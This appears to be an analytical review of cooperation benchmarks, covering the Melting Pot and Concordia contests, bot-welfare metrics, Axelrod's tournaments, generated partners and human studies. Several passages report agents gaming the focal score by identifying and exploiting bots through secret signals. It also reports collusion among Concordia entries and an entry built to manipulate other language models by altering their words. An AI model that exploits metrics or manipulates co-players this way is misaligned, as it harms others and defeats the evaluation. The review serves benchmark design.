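Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal players' returns with the bots' returns for the top 12 teams and watched videos of the games. When a team's focal returns were high, the bots' returns were often low. In one video from Territory: Rooms, two focal players work together to remove the only bot, then share the territory.

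The top two teams also owed their ranks to a few games and did very badly in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner's agents preferred to collect defecting items and then confronted the nearest player, whoever it was. The organizers estimated the abilities of eight submissions, and the winning submission was the weakest of them in this game. A low-ranked submission was the best of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest.

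The scoring rule allowed such uneven results because scores have no upper limit. A team that scores 3.0 in one of four games and 0.4 in the other three averages 1.05. It would beat a team that scores 1.0 in all four, despite falling well short of the best baselines in three games.

The organizers drew three lessons:

1. Hand-written rules overfitted to the focal score more than trained agents did. The organizers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and they hadn't allowed for hand-written ones.
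2. Ranking teams game by game would have stopped them from winning through a few games. More varied scenarios would also have helped, since the hidden ones turned out so similar to the public ones.
3. Using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

An agent that trains only with its own population never meets an outsider, so it can't learn to treat outsiders differently. But the contest's teams could train their agents any way they liked. Tess-v1, a team that used reinforcement learning, gave its agents 1 point in Allelopathic Harvest for removing a player who planted any color other than red, and took away 0.1 for removing one who planted red. In Territory: Rooms, it gave them 1 point for removing a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall.

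Hand-written rules can also be fairly peaceful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, monkey_king's agents tried to cooperate and switched to defection only after others had defected on them repeatedly. The comparison between rules and training rests on a few teams, and the difference may have more to do with the teams' goals than with their methods. "Attack anyone who didn't signal" is easier to write as a rule than to train, but a team can train agents to do it by rewarding that behaviour.

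### Did the best entries have the best social skills?

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the contest's results to find out which skills contributed to the scores. All five authors had also worked on the contest report, so the reanalysis isn't independent.

Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores of each of 26 submissions over blocks of five episodes. This gave 16 results per scenario for most submissions and four for the eight weaker ones, which had played only 20 episodes. The organizers had already tagged each of the 51 scenarios with its social demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. There were 16 tags, but some applied to exactly the same scenarios. After removing the duplicates, the researchers kept the seven tags that went with lower scores: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, prosocial newcomers, and being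 a visitor.

They then fitted a separate statistical model to each submission, using 80% of its results and keeping the rest to check the predictions. The model has an ability $\theta_j$ for each of the seven demands and one further number, the *base chance* $\rho$. It predicts a submission's score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying seven factors:

$$\text{expected score} = \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_7, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j \\ \rho & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

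The factors are multiplied, so a strong ability can't fully make up for a weak one. The table shows some of the estimates for the winner's best submission and two submissions from lower-ranked teams.

| Estimate | Winner | Team 4 | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| Being a visitor | 0.974 | 0.508 | 0.635 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.700 | 0.678 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.820 | 0.705 |
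| Prosocial newcomers | 0.419 | 0.584 | 0.548 |

In a scenario that makes none of the seven demands, the model predicts about 0.29 for the winner (0.837⁷) and 0.23 for the Team 4 submission. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the order reverses, with 0.14 for the winner and 0.23 for Team 4. (The paper describes the base chance as the probability of success when there are no demands, but by its own formula that would be $\rho^7$, so small differences in base chance matter more than they seem to.)

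The same pattern appeared more widely. Higher-scoring submissions had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and convention following. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly differed between submissions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward social skills. They conclude that this applied to some trained agents as well as to the winner's hand-written rules.

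The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Many of the demands are rare, so most of the seven factors in a typical scenario come from the base chance. A submission with a high average score will therefore almost automatically get a high base chance, whether it exploits strangers or is just good at the games. Tešić and colleagues also mention general competence as a possible explanation.

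Tešić and colleagues dropped six distinct tags because they weren't associated with lower scores among the main submissions. If the top teams had social skills that helped them in scenarios with those tags, the seven abilities would not reflect those skills. Tešić and colleagues suggest that future work could include such demands, but the contest has too little data for that.

The model also doesn't account for which game is being played, so a low estimate for reciprocity could partly reflect poor performance in a game that often requires it. This may be true of the winner, whose agents mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The demands predicted the scores of several submissions poorly, and Tešić and colleagues left those submissions out when they compared abilities.

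The analysis shows that a team can rank higher than another on the leaderboard but lower in a particular social skill. For reciprocity, the likely range is 0.38 to 0.45 for the winner and 0.74 to 0.91 for the Team 4 submission. The winner's near-perfect estimate as a visitor is harder to interpret, because an agent can do well in that role by adapting to the majority or by exploiting it.

### Measuring what happens to the bots

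Researchers can look for exploitation more directly by measuring the bots' returns. Leibo and colleagues proposed this in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues repeated the proposal in 2022, a year before the contest. Both papers suggest that the effect on the bots may indicate how trained agents would affect people.

The *background per-capita return* is the bots' mean return. With *n* bots whose returns are $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, it is

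$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}{n}$$

The *background positive-income equality* measures how evenly the bots' returns are distributed. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and it counts any negative return as zero:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left|r_i^+ - r_j^+\right|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^+}, \qquad r_i^+ = \max(0, r_i)$$

Suppose four bots earn 4, 4, 0 and 0. Four pairs have a difference of 4, and the other pairs have no difference. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 8 × 4 = 32. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and *Q* is 1 − 32/64 = 0.5.

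If all the bots earn the same positive amount, *Q* is 1. Leibo and colleagues write that it is 0 when only one bot earns anything, but the formula gives 1/*n*. A value of 0.25 therefore means complete inequality among four bots but not among twelve, which makes *Q* harder to compare across scenarios with different numbers of bots.

Neither measure is enough by itself. If a focal population reduces four bots from 10 points each to 1 point each, *Q* stays at 1 because their scores are still equal. *Q* also counts negative scores as 0. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player hit twice in quick succession loses 10 points, so a bot can end the game with −50 and count the same as one that ends with 0. The background per-capita return falls in both cases, but it doesn't show whether one bot was harmed or all of them.

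Leibo and colleagues used the two measures to compare selfish and prosocial agents. On average, the bots earned more when they played with prosocial agents. This was expected, although these agents had trained to increase their own group's reward and had never played with the bots. The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned to do their share of the work.

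The prosocial agents usually didn't make the bots' returns less equal. In Chicken, though, they greatly increased the bots' mean return but made the returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this was because the prosocial agents were easy to exploit, but not every bot found one.

The prosocial agents had lower focal scores on average, so ranking by focal score alone would have placed them below agents that were worse for the bots, much as in the contest.

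Leibo and colleagues left out zero-sum games, where the bots lose whatever the focal players win. They also left out resident scenarios because these have few bots, although recognizing one's own group can make a large difference there. Running more episodes would partly make up for the small number of bots. A single bot that plays 80 episodes provides 80 returns, enough for a useful mean. But the equality measure *Q* is meaningless with a single bot, since it equals 1 whenever the bot earns anything.

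### When the bots are supposed to lose

Exploiting the bots is sometimes the intended solution, so a low return for the bots doesn't always mean the focal agents are at fault. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario with one visitor and seven cooperating bots, Leibo and colleagues write that a rational visitor should exploit the bots. In Chicken, they call playing hawk the correct policy for a visitor among bots that play dove.

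The designers recommend group recognition in one case. When six focal residents meet two cooperating bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the focal players should identify the bots before defecting on them, to avoid defecting on each other. The contest's public scenarios included versions of both Prisoner's Dilemma tests, so teams that tried to distinguish focal players from bots were following the designers' advice.

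This fits badly with the contest's definition of cooperative intelligence. With the payoffs used earlier, two cooperators get 6 points in total, while a defector and a cooperator get 5. The visitor's best move for the focal score therefore lowers the group's total. A visitor can still do fairly well by cooperating with these bots, as the organizers wanted, but it scores higher by exploiting them.

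In other scenarios, the bots have done something to deserve a lower return. In the 2021 version of Allelopathic Harvest, fifteen residents who prefer red face a bot that keeps planting green, and Leibo and colleagues recommend zapping it. In Commons Harvest: Open, they recommend zapping bots that are about to strip a patch of apples. These bots may lose reward because the focal players are protecting a resource that everyone uses.

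The altruistic bots in Clean Up rarely eat apples, so they earn little even if the focal players treat them well. It makes little sense to compare their returns with those of free riders, who eat all the time. Researchers should compare bots' returns within one scenario, for example when the same bots play with different focal populations. If two focal populations both do well in Territory: Rooms but the bots earn far less with one of them, the videos are worth watching to see whether those focal players defended themselves or attacked first.

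### Better ways to score a contest

A contest about cooperation could keep the focal return as its main measure and add others. Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, but they mention two alternatives. Rawlsian welfare is the return of the worst-off player, and Nash welfare is the product of all the returns.

In an invented example from Territory: Rooms, eight focal players and one bot can share the map peacefully, or the focal players can remove the bot early and divide its room among themselves.

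| Measure | Peaceful sharing | Bot removed |
|---|---|---|
| Return of each focal player | 10 | 11.1 |
| Return of the bot | 10 | 2 |
| Sum of all nine returns | 90 | 90.8 |
| Lowest return | 10 | 2 |

Removing the bot raises the focal score. It also raises the sum of the nine returns, because the focal players gain slightly more in total than the bot loses. The lowest return falls by 80%, and the product of the returns falls by more than half. Adding the sum to the contest's ranking might therefore not have discouraged this behaviour, which would have been visible in the bot's own return or the lowest return.

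These measures can create new problems if teams compete on them. An agent that only cleans the river and never eats would help the bots in Clean Up a great deal, but it wouldn't achieve its own goals. Organizers could rank teams by focal return but require that the bots earn at least as much as they do with a reference population. They would have to waive that requirement in scenarios where the bots are meant to lose, or leave those scenarios out.

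Tešić and colleagues recommend better tags for the scenarios, with no duplicates and with enough scenarios for each demand. Organizers could then check whether a high-ranked team does well in scenarios that require a particular social skill. Including the game in the analysis would help keep a weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma from being mistaken for a general lack of reciprocity.

Organizers could also test directly for secret signals by adding a bot that copies them. If focal players in Territory: Rooms leave alone a bot that fires its claiming beam at the start but attack an otherwise identical bot that doesn't, they are responding to the signal, not to how the bot treats them. The organizers would have to study the submissions first, since each team can invent its own signal.

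Trivedi and colleagues expected to apply what they had learned to the next contest. That contest, held in 2024, focused on cooperation among language models, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*. Agents that communicate in words have many more ways to recognize their own kind than players lined up at a wall.

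## What other ways are there to choose unfamiliar co-players?

Melting Pot's designers decide in advance how each bot should behave. Researchers can also let other people submit the co-players, have a program generate them, vary the game as well as the co-players, or recruit human players.

| Source of co-players | Realism | Control | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots specified by hand | Only habits the designers thought of | High | Much design work for each game, then cheap | High if the bots are public |
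| Other people's entries | Tactics that no organizer planned | Low | A contest to run and many people's work | High only if all the code survives |
| Generated populations | Broad, but perhaps unlike people | Moderate | Mostly computing | High if everyone reuses the same population |
| New environments as well as new partners | Closer to everyday use | High if researchers also test each change alone | Partners must be able to play in every environment | High if the environments are public |
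| Human players | Highest | Low | High for every new test | Low |

Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison. They rate hand-written specialists as varied and unlike the usual training partners, but expensive and hard to extend to new games. Melting Pot reduces that expense by leaving much of the work to reinforcement learning. (Wang and colleagues give their own generated partners top marks in every column, so the ratings are partly an argument for their toolkit.)

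### Axelrod's tournaments

In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time, so the entrants supplied one another's unfamiliar co-players. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

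People who enter a tournament can design their entries in response to earlier results, whereas a fixed set of bots stays the same. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that Axelrod published the main results of his first tournament before inviting entries for the second, so the new entrants could prepare for opponents like Tit for Tat.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that the code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost, and that the entries for the second survive but the final tournament program does not. They got the old entries running and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a strategy by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won about 31%. The two averaged 2.88 and 2.86 points per move, so Axelrod's single tournament could easily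 have had a different winner.

The strategy that originally came second fell to twelfth place. Its code contained a bug that could carry information from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues used a corrected version, but they couldn't tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

They also added newer strategies and found that the original field had been especially favorable to Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat was hard to beat while the original entries made up most of the field, but several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents or when moves sometimes went wrong. A tournament win therefore depends on which other strategies entered. Melting Pot scores also depend on which bots are chosen, but the benchmark's designers can explain each choice.

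### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest, for agents based on language models, used both the designers' bots and other contestants' entries as co-players. The agents describe in words what they want to do, and a "Game Master" program decides what happens next. Smith and colleagues published the results in December 2025.

The contest had five games, or substrates, including one in which merchants haggle over fruit and another in which workers decide whether to strike. Each of the 25 teams submitted a single agent for all five, whereas teams in the Melting Pot contest could write separate rules for each game. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model.

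The organizers kept Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes, but in most of their scenarios an agent can achieve its own goal only by finding an arrangement that also benefits others. This avoids the main problem of the 2023 contest, where teams could gain by exploiting the bots. It also makes the test narrower, because an agent that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so would do as well as one that would cooperate anyway.

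Smith and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. In their general protocol, an agent's score is the share of players in the scenario who act cooperatively, so an agent that provokes others into defecting lowers its own score. In their account of the contest, a language model scores the outcome for each agent, and the ranking depends on these individual returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation also announced a ranking by average returns. So the contest seems to have relied on its choice of scenarios, rather than the scoring rule, to discourage exploitation.

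The final test used 14 hidden scenarios. The mean score was 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its theoretical maximum. This score isn't comparable with a Melting Pot performance score, where 1 is the best result any agent has achieved. Only five entries did significantly better than the organizers' "rational agent" baseline.

The five best entries and the rational agent then played one another in a final. Smith and colleagues mention both a "top five" and a "top six", but their tables show six agents in the final. They were ranked by Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins.

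| Agent | Elo rating with the designers' bots | Elo rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent | 1477 | 1459 |

The leader of the first round came last in the final, below the baseline. This may be partly chance, since the top five were so close in the first round that the leader's expected win rate against the fifth-placed agent was only about 54%. Three other ranking methods placed the first-round leader fourth in the final instead of last, but taehun_cgcal won under every method. Its team had designed it to look for common ground with the other agents while taking its own expected profit into account.

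Smith and colleagues warn that several participants scored much higher in development than in the final test, and suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the development scenarios. Participants also complained that the organizers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which could account for some of the difference.

Two teams entered agents that tried to recognize their own kind, as the Melting Pot winners had. One looked for copies of itself, and the other looked for colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. They came 20th and 23rd of the 26 agents, including the baseline. This approach evidently wasn't enough to win here, though these agents may have had other weaknesses.

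Another team said its agent repeated and subtly altered what opponents had said, to exploit the weaknesses of language models. A designer of test bots might never have thought of that. But teams also watched the leaderboard and adjusted their agents to match what seemed to work, so the 25 entries weren't developed independently.

Contests like this are expensive. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey still felt short of computing power. The results should be easier to repeat than Axelrod's, because Smith and colleagues released the agents' code and named the software version they used.

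### Generated populations

*PopGen* automates much of a bot designer's job. A language model describes different ways to play a game and turns each description into a program. Another model checks the program's gameplay against the description. If they don't match, the first model gets feedback and tries again.

The researchers used the programs as training partners. In *Overcooked*, they trained agents with pools of eight partners. Each pool had one to eight different partners, and copies filled the remaining places so that the amount of training stayed the same. With only one or two different partners, every agent earned almost no reward with at least one unfamiliar test partner. With three or more, the average reward with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. Adding the fourth partner raised the average reward by 34%, and further partners added little.

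The researchers wrote the four test partners for each game by hand, without language models. The table compares the researchers' *Overcooked* agents with agents trained using CoMeDi, a method that generates partners with incompatible habits.

| Test partner | Reward of the agents trained with generated programs | Reward of the CoMeDi agents |
|---|---|---|
| Only fills the pot | 36 | 11 |
| Fills the pot and starts cooking | 341 | 81 |
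| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 |
| Mean | 121 | 86 |

The ranking depends on a single partner, the one that fills the pot and starts cooking. Without it, the means would be 47 and 88, and CoMeDi would come first. The two partners that serve also test nearly the same thing, since both leave the onions to the other cook. A larger generated test set might have made the ranking less dependent on one partner.

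A generated population has to meet stricter requirements as a test set than in training, because a partner that strays from its description can still teach an agent something but makes a test score hard to interpret. The programs behaved as described in 66% of the episodes that the judging model checked, compared with 43% for neural networks trained on rewards written by a language model. People wrote the rewards for Melting Pot's bots and checked the results, so those bots aren't necessarily as unreliable, but the figures suggest that a generated test set needs a similar check.

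Researchers would also have to publish one fixed set of partners. *PopGen* can produce a different population each time it runs, so two teams that each generated their own would be using different tests.

The method used to generate partners also matters. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) compared three generators, including the paper's own, XPM-WM. All three reward partners for playing well with copies of themselves and badly with one another. The table shows how many dishes agents served in *Overcooked* with held-out partners from each generator.

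| Test partners made by | Agents trained with LIPO's partners | Agents trained with CoMeDi's partners | Agents trained with XPM-WM's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 5.66 | 5.34 | 4.88 |
| CoMeDi | 6.42 | 6.25 | 6.18 |
| XPM-WM | 4.88 | 3.75 | 6.62 |

The agents trained with XPM-WM's partners came first by a wide margin when the test partners came from the same generator, but last with the other two sets of test partners. A team that generates both its training and test partners can therefore make its method look better than it is. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reduces this problem by separately reporting results with partners trained by other methods.

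Rewarding partners for playing badly with others can also teach them sabotage. Loo and colleagues show this in a game where two players have to meet at a landmark, but either can end the episode by leaving the area. When LIPO's partners were paired with one another, 59% of episodes ended this way on average, compared with 9% for CoMeDi and 1% for Loo and colleagues' own approach. No agent can do well with a saboteur, so saboteurs are useless for testing cooperation. Melting Pot's ready-made bots save researchers the work of generating partners and screening out the bad ones.

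### Changing the game as well as the partner

Melting Pot keeps the substrate the same in training and testing, so an unfamiliar map can't explain a low score. But a household robot would have to deal with new people in new homes. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar environments.

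In one of their games, two players are rewarded only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. The researchers tested agents in all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar partners and familiar or unfamiliar goal locations. Every method did well when both were familiar. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved, even if they had practiced with varied partners.

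One method, CEC, trains an agent with copies of itself in many environments. Its agents coped with moved goals but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the goals and the partners changed, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the researchers' own method, CECP, which varies both partners and environments.

A Melting Pot scenario covers only one of the four combinations, a familiar place with unfamiliar partners. It could reveal CEC's trouble with strangers, but not the other agents' dependence on a fixed map. If a test changed both the place and the partners, nobody could tell which change had caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues can separate the two effects because they tested all four combinations.

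In *Overcooked*, the methods that train in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones. In the five standard kitchens, CECP scored higher on average with unfamiliar partners than these older methods did, even though they had trained in each of those kitchens and CECP had trained only in others. Varying the environment in training may therefore help agents deal with unfamiliar partners even if the test uses a single map. Melting Pot's rules would allow this kind of training.

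A fixed map also makes it easier to write rules by hand. AIcrowd named the four games of the 2023 Melting Pot contest in advance, and the winners' agents began Clean Up by walking to the west wall, which might not have worked on a different map. In the Concordia contest, the organizers changed the time and place of the stories and the number of players for the final test. These changes are another reason unfamiliar co-players may not fully explain the lower scores there.

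Changing maps would be difficult in Melting Pot because the bots would have to handle the new maps too. A bot that had learned to guard one doorway might wander on a new map, and the focal players would get a low score because of its failure. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training the partners in many environments as well. Designers would have to retrain many of Melting Pot's bots and check them again.

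### Human partners

Human players are the most realistic test for agents meant to work with people. Loo and colleagues recruited 40 people from their university, and each played 20 games of *Overcooked* with agents trained on partners from the three generators. All three kinds of agent scored similarly with people. Loo and colleagues consider this consistent with their tests on held-out artificial partners, in which the average scores were also fairly close.

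This only weakly supports using bots in place of people. If three agents are about equally good, almost any reasonable set of partners will give them similar scores. To test whether bots can identify the better agent, researchers need agents whose scores clearly differ when they play with people.

The separate results are less reassuring than the averages. With XPM-WM's partners, one kind of agent served 6.62 dishes and another only 3.75. A researcher who used only those partners would have wrongly expected a large difference when the agents played with people. Researchers therefore have to check each set of bots before using it as a substitute for people, as Wang and colleagues' comparison with human players also showed.

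An average also doesn't show how agents do with different kinds of people. The agents trained with XPM-WM's partners served 1.3 more dishes than their average with people who often picked up onions, and 1.3 fewer with people who rarely did. This difference was larger than for the other two kinds of agent. Loo and colleagues write that the agents trained with XPM-WM's partners varied least with their partners' habits, which is true when all the differences are added up.

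The results were clearer in Zhang and colleagues' study, in which 73 people each played one game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. CECP agents earned significantly more than the others, and people found them more adaptable and less frustrating. CECP had also come first in tests with artificial partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) tested agents with 20 people in five unfamiliar kitchens. Its agents did better than their rivals in every kitchen except the hardest.

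Bots trained to imitate people are a compromise, but they need recordings of human play. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) points out that the limited amount and quality of these recordings restrict what the bots can do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the imitation bot for each kitchen learned from only three to five recorded games. Such a bot may copy a few people's habits quite well but still be a poor stand-in for people in general.

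Cost is the main reason not to use people as co-players in every test. Zhang and colleagues paid each participant $11 for about half an hour, which came to roughly $800 for 438 short games. The final round of the 2023 Melting Pot contest normally took 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios, or 4,080 episodes per submission. At the same price per game, using one person per episode would cost about $7,500 per submission. The real cost would be higher because many scenarios would need several people at once. People also get better at a game as they play, so the last agent they meet has a more skilled partner than the first.

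Researchers can use bots to decide which agents are worth testing with people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) did this with three groups of held-out partners: a model of human play, agents from other training runs, and untrained agents that stood in for unskilled partners. The paper calls performance with such partners a "cheap proxy" for performance with humans.

All of these human studies used cooking games in which both players want the same thing, so they don't show how well Melting Pot's bots stand in for people when interests conflict. In Clean Up, for example, some bots stop cleaning when too few others help, but researchers would have to watch people play to find out whether people stop at the same point.
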